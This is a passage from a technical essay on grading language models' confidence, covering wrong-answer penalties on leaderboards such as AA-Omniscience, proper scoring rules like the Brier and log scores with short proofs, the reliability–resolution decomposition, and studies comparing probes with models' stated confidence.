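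A model that knew its chance of being right, and followed the rule, would never average below zero. We can't tell from the scores whether a model misjudged its chances or failed to follow the rule. The article attributes the negative scores to overconfidence, which was also the main problem in the contract experiment by Barkan, Black and Sourbut.

### What current leaderboards reward

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a prominent leaderboard that penalises errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The main score runs from −100 to 100 and amounts to the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so L is 1. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, the best score in the original paper was 4.8, by Claude 4.1 Opus, one of only three models above zero. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops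 new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro then scored 13, mostly because it got more answers right.

Scores have since risen a long way. In October 2026 the company launched a new version without the questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. The results on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page at the start of November had a different leader for each of three metrics:

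- Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.
- Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%.
- Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest "hallucination rate", 4%. This is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct.

The published figures imply that Fable 5.1 got about 68% right and 22% wrong, and that Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 therefore scores higher with no penalty but 8 points lower at L = 1. If the answers stayed the same, Fable 5.1 would score about 2 and Carbon about 44 at L = 3. At L = 9, Fable 5.1 would score about −130 and Carbon about 14. Carbon's score at L = 9 is much higher than those of the four models in the Nature experiment at that penalty, although the questions are different.

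The hallucination rate has a serious flaw as a measure on its own, because a model that never answers gets a perfect 0%. In September 2026, a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' earlier version, at 1%. A model can also lower its rate by withholding correct answers. If it gets 70 questions right and 25 wrong and abstains on 5, its rate is 25 out of 30, or 83%. If it also withholds ten of its correct answers, the rate falls to 25 out of 40, or 63%.

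This matters because the company's overall ranking uses the hallucination rate instead of the net score. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of its Intelligence Index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. Suppose the model with 70 right answers, 25 wrong answers and 5 abstentions replaces one abstention with a right answer. Its accuracy rises by one point, which adds 0.10 to the index, but its hallucination rate rises from 83.3% to 86.2%, which subtracts 0.14. Its index score therefore falls by about 0.04, even though it gave one more right answer and no more wrong ones.

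Another part of the same index still doesn't penalise wrong guesses. HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions from a revised Humanity's Last Exam, makes up 10% of the index and gives credit only for right answers.

### Choosing the penalty

A penalty for wrong answers corrects the incentive to guess, but someone has to choose its size, L. Each value of L tests only one confidence cut-off, just as thresholded accuracy does. Testing at several penalties, as Kalai and colleagues did, covers more cut-offs, and developers can also build training rewards from many penalties.

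The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how the model is used. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym, which does little harm, with a wrong figure for how many people a lift can carry. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but don't quantify the differences.

Users rarely state how confident a model should be before it answers. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine doesn't specify a nine-point penalty for a wrong answer. A model could follow every stated rubric and still guess in ordinary conversation, so Kalai and colleagues accept that tests with unstated scoring are closer to real use. Such tests can also show whether a model judges for itself how serious an error would be.

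A high penalty can also lead a model to withhold answers that users would have wanted. Claude Opus 4.5 got 37% of the SimpleQA questions right by default and 46% when told to guess. It had abstained on about a third of the questions, so its guesses on those were probably right a little over a quarter of the time. Withholding them was correct at L = 1, but a user who only wanted a lead to check would have been better off with the guesses.

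No choice of L can satisfy both users, because a model that only answers or abstains must apply one threshold for everyone. If the model has a 0.6 chance of being right, it must either give the answer as if it were certain or abstain. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting responses into right, wrong and abstained provides no category for "I would guess". An answer with a stated confidence of 0.6 would let each user apply their own threshold, but none of these scoring rules rewards the model for stating that number accurately.

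## Why do proper scoring rules reward an honest probability?

To reward a model for an accurate 0.6, a score has to depend on the number itself as well as the side of a cut-off it falls on. The Brier score does this with squared error. A report c costs (1 − c)² if the answer is right and c² if it is wrong, so a report of 0.6 costs 0.16 or 0.36. The model's score is its average cost over all the questions. (Brier added the squared errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so the scores in the 1950 paper are twice as large as modern ones.)

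The log score uses a logarithm instead, with a minus sign so that lower is again better. A report of c scores −ln c if the answer is right and −ln(1 − c) if it is wrong, so a report of 0.6 scores 0.51 if right and 0.92 if wrong.

Both are proper scoring rules. A rule is proper if no report has a lower expected penalty than the true chance of being right, whatever that chance is. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty. A rule that gave every report the same penalty would be proper but not strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the idea back at least to a 1952 paper by Good, and the term to Winkler and Murphy in 1968.

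### Two short proofs

Suppose an answer has chance p of being right and the model reports c. The expected Brier penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) doesn't contain c, so the report can't change it. The other term, (c − p)², is zero when c equals p and positive otherwise, so only the honest report minimizes the average penalty. If p is 0.9, the average penalty is 0.09 for reporting 0.9, 0.098 for reporting 0.99 and 0.242 for reporting 0.51.

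For the log score, the expected penalty is

−p ln c − (1 − p) ln(1 − c),

and its slope as c changes is (c − p)/(c(1 − c)). The slope is negative when c is below p and positive when c is above it. The penalty falls until the report reaches p and then rises, so the log score is strictly proper too.

The algebra holds whether p is how often such answers are right or how likely the reporter thinks this one is to be right. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, take p to be the forecaster's belief. The proof then identifies the report that the reporter expects to have the lowest penalty. If p is the actual frequency, the proof identifies the report with the lowest average penalty over many questions, so a reporter who sincerely states mistaken beliefs can still score badly.

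A language model writes its confidence as a token, so it must choose from a limited list of numbers. *ConfTuner* (2025) adapts the Brier score to this case by averaging the penalty over the confidence tokens the model might produce. The average is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the token closest to its chance of answering correctly.

The leftover term p(1 − p) makes Brier scores hard to compare across different answers. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which uses the Brier score to grade models on four-choice questions, gives 0.1875 as the expected score for random guessing with an honest report of 0.25. An honest report of 0.5 on an answer with an even chance of being correct has a worse expected score, 0.25, although the answer is more likely to be correct. Gneiting and Raftery caution that scores are directly comparable only on exactly the same set of forecasting situations.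 Two models that take the same test still give different answers, so their Brier scores differ partly because of the answers and partly because of the reports.

### Why not just measure the distance?

The absolute difference between report and outcome seems a more natural penalty than its square. It costs 1 − c for a right answer and c for a wrong one, so the expected penalty is

p(1 − c) + (1 − p)c = p + c(1 − 2p).

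This is a straight line in c, so its lowest point is at one end. The best report is 1 if p is above a half and 0 if p is below it. When p is 0.9, the average penalty is 0.18 for an honest report and only 0.10 for a report of 1.

Under the absolute difference, raising a report c slightly lowers the penalty for a right answer by as much as it raises the penalty for a wrong one, whatever the value of c. If the answer is more likely to be right than wrong, a higher report therefore always lowers the expected penalty. Under the Brier score, which squares the difference, the reduction is proportional to 1 − c and the increase is proportional to c. As c rises, the reduction shrinks and the increase grows, and the two balance on average exactly when c equals p, the probability that the answer is right.

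*A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) gives an example in which the absolute difference favours absurd probabilities over sensible ones. An urn holds a red, a green and a blue ball, and someone draws one at random. A person who gives each colour a probability of 1/3 is off by 2/3 on the colour drawn and 1/3 on each of the others, for a total error of 4/3. A person who gives every colour a probability of zero has ruled out every possible outcome, yet has a total error of only 1, whichever ball is drawn.

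*REHEARSE* (2025) has language models play a confidence game and compares the log score with a "symmetric linear" rule, which it wrongly describes as strictly proper. With k answer options and a reported confidence of c, the linear rule adds c − 1/k to the score for a right answer and subtracts the same amount for a wrong one. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected score is (2p − 1)(c − 1/k), so the best report is the highest allowed confidence when p is above 1/2 and the lowest when p is below 1/2. The two rules gave similar results, with an average difference of only 0.007 in the Brier score. But the models used the record of the game as context for their later reasoning, so the experiment compared the rules as feedback and doesn't show what would happen if a model were trained to maximise the linear score.

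### Regrading the five reporters

These are the average penalties for the five invented reporters on their 100 shared answers:

| Reporter | Brier score | Log score | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.150 | 0.468 | 0.300 |
| Extreme | 0.196 | 0.929 | 0.206 |
| Flat | 0.240 | 0.673 | 0.480 |
| Hedger | 0.244 | 0.681 | 0.494 |
| Sure | 0.363 | 1.229 | 0.410 |

Thresholded accuracy at a cut-off of 0.5 gives Honest, Extreme and Hedger the same 80%. The Brier score separates them and ranks Honest first. The absolute difference ranks Extreme first. It also ranks Sure above Flat, although each gives one number for every question and Flat's number is the correct average.

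Hedger's confidence reports, unlike Flat's, distinguish easy questions from hard ones. Hedger still has a slightly worse Brier score because its numbers are so far from the true chances that the error outweighs the information in them. Separating these two effects requires splitting the score into parts.

Forecasters often convert the Brier score into a skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the score to that of a reference, such as always reporting the base rate. Honest's skill is 0.375, Flat's is 0 and Sure's is −0.51. These numbers are easier to read, but Jolliffe and Stephenson note that the skill score is no longer proper if the base rate comes from the same questions. The possible gain from misreporting shrinks towards zero as the number of questions grows, so this mostly matters for small tests.

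Flat and Sure are equally uninformative, but a proper score may grade them differently. Jolliffe and Stephenson prove that a proper score cannot give all constant reports the same grade, at least if it is an average of separate penalties for each question.

### Every cut-off at once

Proper scores are closely related to the weighted version of thresholded accuracy. In that version, the penalty is t for a wrong answer with reported confidence above the cut-off t, and 1 − t for a right answer with reported confidence below it.

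Now suppose a grader applies every cut-off from 0 to 1 to the same report and averages the charges.

- If the answer is wrong, the report c incurs a charge of t at every cut-off below c. Adding these up (integrating t from 0 to c) gives c²/2.
- If the answer is right, it incurs a charge of 1 − t at every cut-off from c upwards. Integrating 1 − t from c to 1 gives (1 − c)²/2.

These are exactly half the Brier penalties. Honest's total charges over the 100 questions were 8, 10 and 7 at cut-offs of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Averaged over all cut-offs, its total charge is 7.5, half its total Brier penalty of 15.

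Averaging over cut-offs also distinguishes between reports that a single cut-off would score the same. Suppose p is 0.6 and a model reports 0.8. At any cut-off below 0.6 or above 0.8, the inflated report leads to the same decision as an honest one, so it adds no expected loss. At a cut-off t between 0.6 and 0.8, it leads a user to accept an answer they would have rejected given an honest report, which adds an expected loss of t − 0.6. Integrated over the cut-offs from 0.6 to 0.8, the added loss is 0.02, which is half of (0.8 − 0.6)².

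A grader can also give some cut-offs more weight than others. With a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), the penalty at each cut-off becomes 1/(1 − t) for a wrong answer and 1/t for a right one. Integrating over the same ranges gives the log score, which is −ln(1 − c) for a wrong answer and −ln c for a right one. Its weight at a cut-off of 0.99 is about 25 times its weight at 0.5. Flores and colleagues describe the log score as spreading its weight evenly over log-odds, so cut-offs between 0.9 and 0.988 count for as much in total as those between 0.5 and 0.9.

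Schervish proved in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989) that, under some technical conditions, every proper scoring rule is a weighted mixture of cut-offs like this. The rule is strictly proper if every range of cut-offs, however narrow, gets some weight. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) gives a proof that is easier to follow, under more restrictive assumptions.

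Savage described proper rules geometrically in 1971. If expected penalty is plotted against p, each fixed report c gives a straight line, and the penalties of honest reports form a curve. For the Brier score, this curve is the arch p(1 − p), and each report's line touches it at p = c and lies above it everywhere else. Gneiting and Raftery give a rigorous version of the result, in which every arch of this kind produces a proper rule, and a strictly proper one if the arch has no straight stretches. With a single cut-off, the arch has two straight sides, and all reports on the same side of the cut-off share a line.

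Choosing a proper score therefore means choosing which decisions matter. Levinstein's example is the chance that a house burns down in the next year. The difference between 0.01 and 0.0001 matters a great deal to someone buying insurance, so the log score's emphasis on the extremes suits this case fairly well. But the log score is too sensitive to the difference between one in a million and one in ten million, which changes nothing in practice. The Brier score suits someone who has no idea which cut-off they will face and has as much at stake at each one.

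A strictly proper rule can still give almost no incentive to be accurate over much of its range. Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, describe one that puts nearly all its weight around a cut-off of 0.25, so it gives nearly the same score to a forecaster who always says 0.5 and one who always says 0.85. The Brier score has a milder version of this problem. Overstating a 0.9 chance as 0.95 raises the average penalty by only 0.0025, which would be hard to detect on a short test.

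### Confident errors

The Brier and log scores differ most on confident errors:

| Report on a wrong answer | Brier penalty | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite |

When an answer is wrong, raising the reported confidence from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.19 to the Brier penalty but makes the log penalty infinite. For this reason, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends the log score when the main aim is to avoid catastrophic false confidence.

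The Brier score penalizes overstatement and understatement equally, but the log score does not. Reporting 0.99 when the chance is 0.9 adds 0.0081 to the expected Brier penalty, and so does reporting 0.9 when the chance is 0.99. With the log score, the overstatement adds 0.144 and the understatement 0.071. According to *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007), Savage showed that only the quadratic rule has this symmetry for yes-or-no questions. The Brier score is a version of the quadratic rule.

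These differences explain why Extreme is second by Brier score but fourth by log score. Because both scores are proper, neither Extreme nor Flat can beat Honest in expectation, but either can beat the other. On 20 of the 100 questions, Extreme gave a probability of only 0.01 to what happened. The total penalty for those 20 errors is 19.6 under the Brier score, less than Flat's 24 for the whole test, but 92 under the log score, more than Flat's 67.

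On a single right-or-wrong question, the Brier and log scores always agree about which of two reports did better. They can disagree only on total penalties over several questions. Merkle and Steyvers used both scores to rank ten members of the public who had forecast the same 21 world events, and the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.15, where 1 would mean identical rankings. One forecaster came third by Brier score but last by log score, because they often gave extreme probabilities and some were wrong.

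Bickel found that the quadratic and log scores ranked 1,030 Stanford students almost identically, with a correlation of 0.991. The students, tested over five years, gave probabilities for the options in a multiple-choice exam. The exam used the log score, so they had good reason to avoid extreme probabilities. Language models may be more like the overconfident forecaster. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that their stated confidence often clusters near 0.95 or 1.00, where the choice of score matters most.

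An infinite penalty is also a practical problem, because a single wrong report of 1 makes the whole average infinite. Developers usually avoid this by capping the penalty. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* keeps every report at least one in a million away from 0 and 1, which caps the penalty at 13.8. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains models to forecast events, describes a log score that treats any probability below 0.001 as 0.001, for a cap of 6.9. If a model always reports 1 and is wrong 10% of the time, its log score is 1.38 with the first cap and 0.69 with the second, so a published log score for such a model is hard to interpret unless the cap is published too.

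*AlphaBet* also shows that its cap on the penalty makes the log score improper. If the chance of error is below about 0.27%, a model scores better by reporting certainty than by reporting the true probability, because the capped penalty is too small to outweigh the gain. The distortion is tiny, and the Brier score avoids it because it needs no cap.

In *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, Greenberg (2018) raises another objection to unlimited penalties, arguing that one terrible prediction shouldn't decide a person's overall score. If it can, comparing people fairly takes many more predictions, and the person may see little point in continuing. Greenberg, who helped build an app that trains people to give better probabilities, would give up propriety in some cases for a score that people find easier to learn from.

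### What the proofs assume

Both proofs assume that the answer is fixed before the model reports its confidence. If the score also influences which answer the model gives, the best choice of answer may depend on the scoring rule. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) finds that the Brier and log scores behave differently in this case.

The proofs also treat the correctness label as the true outcome. Suppose a model's answers are right 90% of the time, and the grader marks one in ten right answers as wrong but never marks a wrong answer as right. The model then gets the best expected score by reporting 0.81, the chance that the grader will mark the answer right. A strictly proper score rewards reporting the true probability of the label, so a model trained with a faulty grader learns to predict the grader's errors as well.

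Finally, the reporter must care only about the expected score. Bickel explains that risk-averse people move their reports towards the middle to avoid large penalties, while people who like risk move them towards 0 or 1. In one calculation by Murphy and Winkler, a risk-averse forecaster who believes the chance is 0.9 does best by reporting about 0.64. Bickel found that the effect is small in many situations and usually smallest for the log score.

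Reinforcement learning normally fits the assumption well because it aims to raise the average reward, but choosing the top scorer on a short test does not fit. Suppose every answer has a 0.9 chance of being right, and one model always reports 0.9 while another always reports 1. The overconfident model gets the better Brier score 90% of the time on a single question, about 35% of the time on a test of ten questions, and about 2% of the time on a test of a hundred.

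## What do reliability and resolution show that one score does not?

Hedger and Flat have almost the same Brier score, 0.244 and 0.240, but Hedger's problem is its scale and Flat's is a lack of information. A developer who saw only the two scores wouldn't know which problem to work on.

Murphy separated the two problems in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), by splitting the Brier score into three terms:

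Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

### The three terms

To calculate the terms, a grader first groups together all the answers that have the same confidence report. For each group, let w be its share of all answers, c the report, and a the share of its answers that are right. Let b be the base rate. Then, adding up over the groups (Σ),

- reliability = Σ w(c − a)²
- resolution = Σ w(a − b)²
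- uncertainty = b(1 − b)

Reliability is the average squared gap between reported confidence and observed accuracy. The name is confusing because a high value means the reports are unreliable, and 0 is perfect.

Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy. It is zero if every group has the same accuracy, and it has a minus sign because higher resolution improves the score. The reported confidence c doesn't appear in the formula, so it affects resolution only through how it sorts the answers into groups.

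Uncertainty depends only on the base rate. It is highest, at 0.25, when half the answers are right, and it falls to zero as the base rate approaches 0 or 1. The confidence reports can't change it. The five reporters share the same answers, so their uncertainty is always 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24:

| Reporter | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.150 |
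| Extreme | 0.046 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.196 |
| Flat | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.240 |
| Hedger | 0.094 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.244 |
| Sure | 0.1225 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.3625 |

Honest, Extreme and Hedger sort the answers the same way, so they have the same resolution. Hedger's reliability error is slightly larger than its resolution, so it scores a little worse than Flat. Extreme is worse calibrated than Flat but has a lower (better) Brier score, so a better score doesn't necessarily mean better calibration.

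Resolution also ignores direction. A reporter that got its confidence backwards, giving 0.3 on easy questions and 0.9 on hard ones, would still have a resolution of 0.09. The mistake would show up as a reliability term of 0.36.

### Where the terms come from

An answer with stated confidence c and chance p of being right has an expected Brier penalty of (c − p)² + p(1 − p). The same algebra applies to a group of answers, with the group's accuracy a in place of p. Averaging (c − a)² over the groups gives reliability. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) credits Sanders, an earlier meteorologist, with this first split into two parts.

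The remaining part, the average of a(1 − a), equals b(1 − b) minus the variance of the group accuracies, and that variance is the resolution. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the algebra and describes resolution as the variance of the recalibrated reports, where each report is replaced with the observed accuracy of its group.

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, derives the same terms by comparing the scores of the original forecasts, the recalibrated forecasts, and a constant forecast of the base rate. Reliability is the original score minus the recalibrated score. Resolution is the constant forecast's score minus the recalibrated score, and uncertainty is the constant forecast's score.

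Recalibrating Extreme turns it into Honest, and Flat is the constant forecast. Extreme therefore loses 0.196 − 0.150 = 0.046 by using the wrong scale and gains 0.240 − 0.150 = 0.090 by sorting the answers.

This version also works for other scores. Under the log score, Honest, Extreme and Hedger each have a resolution of 0.205, while the reliability term is 0.461 for Extreme and 0.213 for Hedger. Extreme's scale error is about half Hedger's under the Brier score but more than twice Hedger's under the log score, which penalises confident errors more heavily.

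### What rescaling can repair

Rescaling replaces each reported number with another according to a fixed rule. A rule that turns 0.99 into 0.9 and 0.01 into 0.3 makes Extreme identical to Honest, and a similar rule does the same for Hedger. But Sure always reports the same number, so a rule can only replace it with one other number. The best choice is 0.6, which turns Sure into Flat. This lowers Sure's reliability term from 0.1225 to 0 but leaves its resolution at 0.

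A rule that rescales confidence using only the reported number must treat all answers with the same number alike. It can change the number for a group of such answers or merge two groups, but it can't separate the answers within a group that are more likely to be correct from those that are less likely. Rescaling therefore can't increase resolution, and careless rescaling can reduce it. For example, rounding Hedger's 0.51 and 0.49 to one decimal place makes both 0.5, which removes all of its resolution.

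In their study of Gemma 2 2B, Alves and Vermeersch tested the model's stated number, the probe, and Laya, a separate model that reads the text and outputs a probability. They also applied Platt scaling to each signal, which uses graded answers to fit an S-shaped curve that maps the old numbers to new ones.

| Signal | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Brier score after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
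| Stated number | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Laya | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Probe | 0.07 | 0.064 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Always the base rate | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Before rescaling, the probe's Brier score was no better than that of a constant forecast. The probe had the highest resolution of any signal in the study, but its reliability error cancelled out that advantage. Rescaling cut the error to 0.0001 and gave the probe the best Brier score. The stated number had little scale error, so rescaling hardly improved its score.

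Laya's numbers covered a wide range and matched the observed frequencies well, but its resolution was less than half the probe's. A model's numbers can therefore be varied and well calibrated, yet separate right answers from wrong ones only weakly.

### Comparing models with different accuracy

Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and always reports 0.95. Its Brier score is 0.0475, less than a third of Honest's 0.15, but that score consists entirely of the uncertainty term, 0.95 × 0.05. Its resolution is zero, so its reports don't help anyone find which answers are wrong. The score is low because the answers are usually right, which is a good reason to prefer the model but doesn't show whether its confidence reports are informative.

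The skill score mentioned earlier corrects for this. With the base rate as the reference, it is

1 − Brier score / uncertainty = (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty.

Honest has a skill of 0.375, Extreme 0.18, the 95% model 0, and Hedger −0.02. The maximum is 1, which requires a confidence of 1 on every right answer and 0 on every wrong one.

Skill is a single number, so it can hide the same differences as the Brier score. The 95% model has zero skill because its reliability and resolution are both zero. The probe in the previous table had roughly zero skill before rescaling because its reliability and resolution were both sizeable and cancelled out. Only the separate terms show that rescaling would help the probe and do nothing for the 95% model.

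Models that forecast outside events can also be compared fairly on the questions they both answered. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which tests models on questions from prediction markets, subtracts one model's penalty from the other's on each shared question and averages the differences. This removes the variation caused by some questions being harder than others.

Pairing works less well for confidence reports because two models that take the same test give different answers. To compare only the reports, a researcher can have both models judge the same set of answers, as the five reporters do.

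### Grouping reports into bins

Murphy's formula is exact when every answer in a group has the same report. Signals such as probes rarely produce the same number twice, so researchers usually group reports into bins, such as 0.4 to 0.5, and use the average report in each bin as c. The three terms then no longer add up exactly to the Brier score.

For example, a bin from 0.4 to 0.6 would contain all of Hedger's reports. The average report is 0.5 and the accuracy is 0.6, so reliability is 0.01 and resolution is 0. The terms add up to 0.25, but Hedger's actual Brier score is 0.244. The bin hides that Hedger gave slightly higher reports to the answers that were more likely to be right.

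Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe show in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* that the missing amount is the variance of the reports within each bin, minus twice their covariance with the outcomes. For Hedger that is 0.0001 − 0.006, which accounts for the whole gap. In their example with 4,928 forecasts of sea temperature, using only a few bins made the three-term sum as much as 25% too high.

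Stephenson and colleagues add the missing amount to the resolution term, whereas Siegert's method, which uses score differences, includes it in the reliability term. Two papers can therefore give different reliability and resolution values for the same confidence reports, even if they use the same bins.

Narrower bins reduce this problem but leave fewer answers in each, so chance affects each bin's accuracy more. If every answer has its own bin, each bin's accuracy is either 0 or 1. The estimated resolution then reaches its maximum, which equals the uncertainty, even if the reports are random.

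Suppose 100 answers each have a 0.6 chance of being right and a reporter assigns them at random to ten bins of ten. The true resolution is zero, but by chance some bins will contain eight right answers and others only four, so the estimated resolution will average about 0.022, nearly a quarter of Honest's. With 1,000 answers in ten bins of 100, it falls to about 0.002.

Chance inflates the reliability term too, so even a well-calibrated model looks somewhat miscalibrated on a small test. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* gives an example with expected calibration error, which measures the same gaps as reliability but doesn't square them. A probe's error was 0.015 on about 10,000 answers, but between 0.028 and 0.053 on ten random samples of 500. The probe's Brier score, which doesn't depend on bins, was more stable.

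Siegert has also derived approximate margins of error for the three terms and for their bias-corrected versions. These margins are particularly useful for language models, because the resolution of their stated confidence is often only 0.01 to 0.03.

### Why stated confidence has low resolution

In a 2024 study of verbalized confidence, Yang and colleagues tested 11 models, from Gemma 1.1 2B to GPT-4o, on 10 question sets with 17 ways of asking for confidence. Average accuracy varied from about 0.5 to 0.9 across the question sets, but average confidence stayed high on all of them. Most models used a narrow range of confidence scores, and resolution was generally low.

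Resolution rose slightly with a "combo" prompt, which asked for a best guess and its probability, listed sources of uncertainty to consider, and gave five examples with varied confidence. For the larger models, this prompt also reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy to 7 percentage points.

The study's main measure of informativeness is the variance of the reports, which equals resolution if the reports are perfectly calibrated. Otherwise, it can be far from the resolution. Honest, Extreme and Hedger all have a resolution of 0.09, but the variances of their reports are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.0001. A model could raise this variance just by making its reports more extreme.

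Ghosh and colleagues first rescaled their signals to match observed frequencies, so the remaining differences were mostly in resolution. On 842 questions, 28% of which the models answered correctly, stated confidence had the best reliability term, 0.0017. Agreement among ten sampled answers had a worse reliability term, 0.0081, but twice the resolution, 0.064 against 0.032. Agreement therefore had the better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171.

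Stated confidence looked well calibrated because the rescaled numbers stayed close to the base rate. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, they never rose above 0.5.

### Asking about effort

A model's self-assessment may be more informative if the question is about something other than confidence. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, tested this with 12 models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.0 Flash, on 38 tasks from coding to moral judgement. After each answer, the model rated seven things from 1 to 10:

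- its confidence, effort, understanding and ability
- how pleasant the task was, how relevant it was to the model's goals, and how the model felt about itself

The researchers converted the ratings into stand-ins for probabilities, treating high effort as a sign of likely failure. Averaged across models, effort had the lowest calibration error (their name for the reliability term) and the highest resolution on both standard and hard tasks. Confidence had reasonable resolution but a much higher calibration error. Pleasantness had a fairly low calibration error only because its values stayed near the average, the same flaw Flat had.

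The calibration result depends on how the researchers converted the ratings into probabilities, because an effort rating of 8 doesn't correspond to any particular chance of being right. The resolution result is more robust, since it depends only on how the ratings sort the answers. Effort was usually the best predictor on tasks that needed complex reasoning, while confidence and ability more often did best on tasks that needed recall.

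In another experiment, the models could decline to answer hard questions after reflecting on one of these ratings. Claude was right on 39.4% of the questions it answered after considering effort, compared with 35.2% after considering confidence and 28.2% when it had to answer every question. GPT 5.2 mini's figures were 45.7%, 45.6% and 38.5%, so its accuracy was almost the same whether it considered effort or confidence.

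### A probe against the stated number

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* reports reliability and resolution separately for two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of four factual tests, ten times per question, and stated its confidence from 1 to 100. The researchers also trained a probe to predict whether an answer would be correct from the model's activations just before the answer, using 10,000 separate questions from one of the tests, TriviaQA.

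| Model and test | Stated: reliability | Stated: resolution | Probe: reliability | Probe: resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 0.052 | 0.059 | 0.001 | 0.116 |
| Qwen, EntityQuestions | 0.297 | 0.040 | 0.000 | 0.098 |
| Qwen, NQ-open | 0.207 | 0.023 | 0.009 | 0.077 |
| Qwen, SimpleQA | 0.480 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.004 |
| Ministral, TriviaQA | 0.068 | 0.018 | 0.000 | 0.112 |
| Ministral, EntityQuestions | 0.413 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.075 |
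| Ministral, NQ-open | 0.268 | 0.013 | 0.021 | 0.066 |
| Ministral, SimpleQA | 0.612 | 0.000 | 0.058 | 0.001 |

The probe is better on both reliability and resolution in all eight rows. On TriviaQA, low resolution hurts Qwen's stated confidence about as much as its scale does. On EntityQuestions, most of the disadvantage comes from scale.

The terms are calculated from ten bins, so they don't add up exactly to the Brier score. The paper reports a discrepancy of 0.003 to 0.006 for stated numbers, but its figures for Qwen on NQ-open give 0.017. That is far too small to explain the probe's advantage. Qwen also gave no usable number for 28% of its NQ-open answers. On questions with enough usable numbers, its average Brier score over the four tests was still 0.395, compared with 0.114 for the probe.

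The probe had the advantage of training on graded answers. When the researchers used TriviaQA answers to rescale Qwen's stated numbers, the Brier score of those numbers on that test fell from 0.184 to 0.128, still well above the probe's 0.081. The same rescaling cut the average on the other three tests from 0.468 to 0.236. But always reporting each test's base rate would have scored about 0.17, so rescaling fitted to one set of questions can leave a large scale error on another. The researchers had more success fine-tuning the model to state the probe's numbers.

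The probe's reports for Qwen on SimpleQA had almost no resolution, even though their Brier score of 0.076 was the probe's lowest (best) for Qwen on any of the four tests. Qwen got only about 7% of SimpleQA right, so always reporting the base rate would have scored about 0.061. The probe's skill was therefore about −0.25.

### Equal resolution, unequal usefulness

Two reporters can have the same resolution but differ in usefulness. Suppose a sixth reporter judges the same 100 answers as the other five. It gives 36 answers a confidence of 1, and all of them are correct. It gives the other 64 a confidence of 0.375, and 24 of them are correct. Its resolution is 0.09 and its reliability is 0, the same as Honest's. A user who needs at least 95% accuracy can accept 36 answers from this reporter but none from Honest, whose most confident group is correct only 90% of the time.

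Resolution also depends on the mix of questions. If the 50 easy questions were all about geography and the 50 hard ones all about chemistry, a user who knew the model's accuracy in each subject would learn nothing from Honest's reports. Siegert recommends comparing forecasts with the best easily available alternative, which is often better than the overall base rate. Honest's skill would be 0 instead of 0.375 if measured against each subject's accuracy.

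The same issue affects the results for real models. Ghosh and colleagues rescaled each signal separately for each model and question set, so some of the resolution in their pooled results comes from some sets being harder than others. The probe in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* mainly detected which questions the model knew. When the researchers used it to choose among 16 answers to a TriviaQA question, it picked a correct one 77.8% of the time, barely better than the 76.8% from taking the most common answer. At least one of the 16 answers was correct for 86% of the questions.

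## Can calibration error or a ranking score stand in for a proper score?

Some studies grade confidence reports with expected calibration error (ECE), AUROC or both, but no proper score. ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of reports with similar confidence, weighted by group size. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

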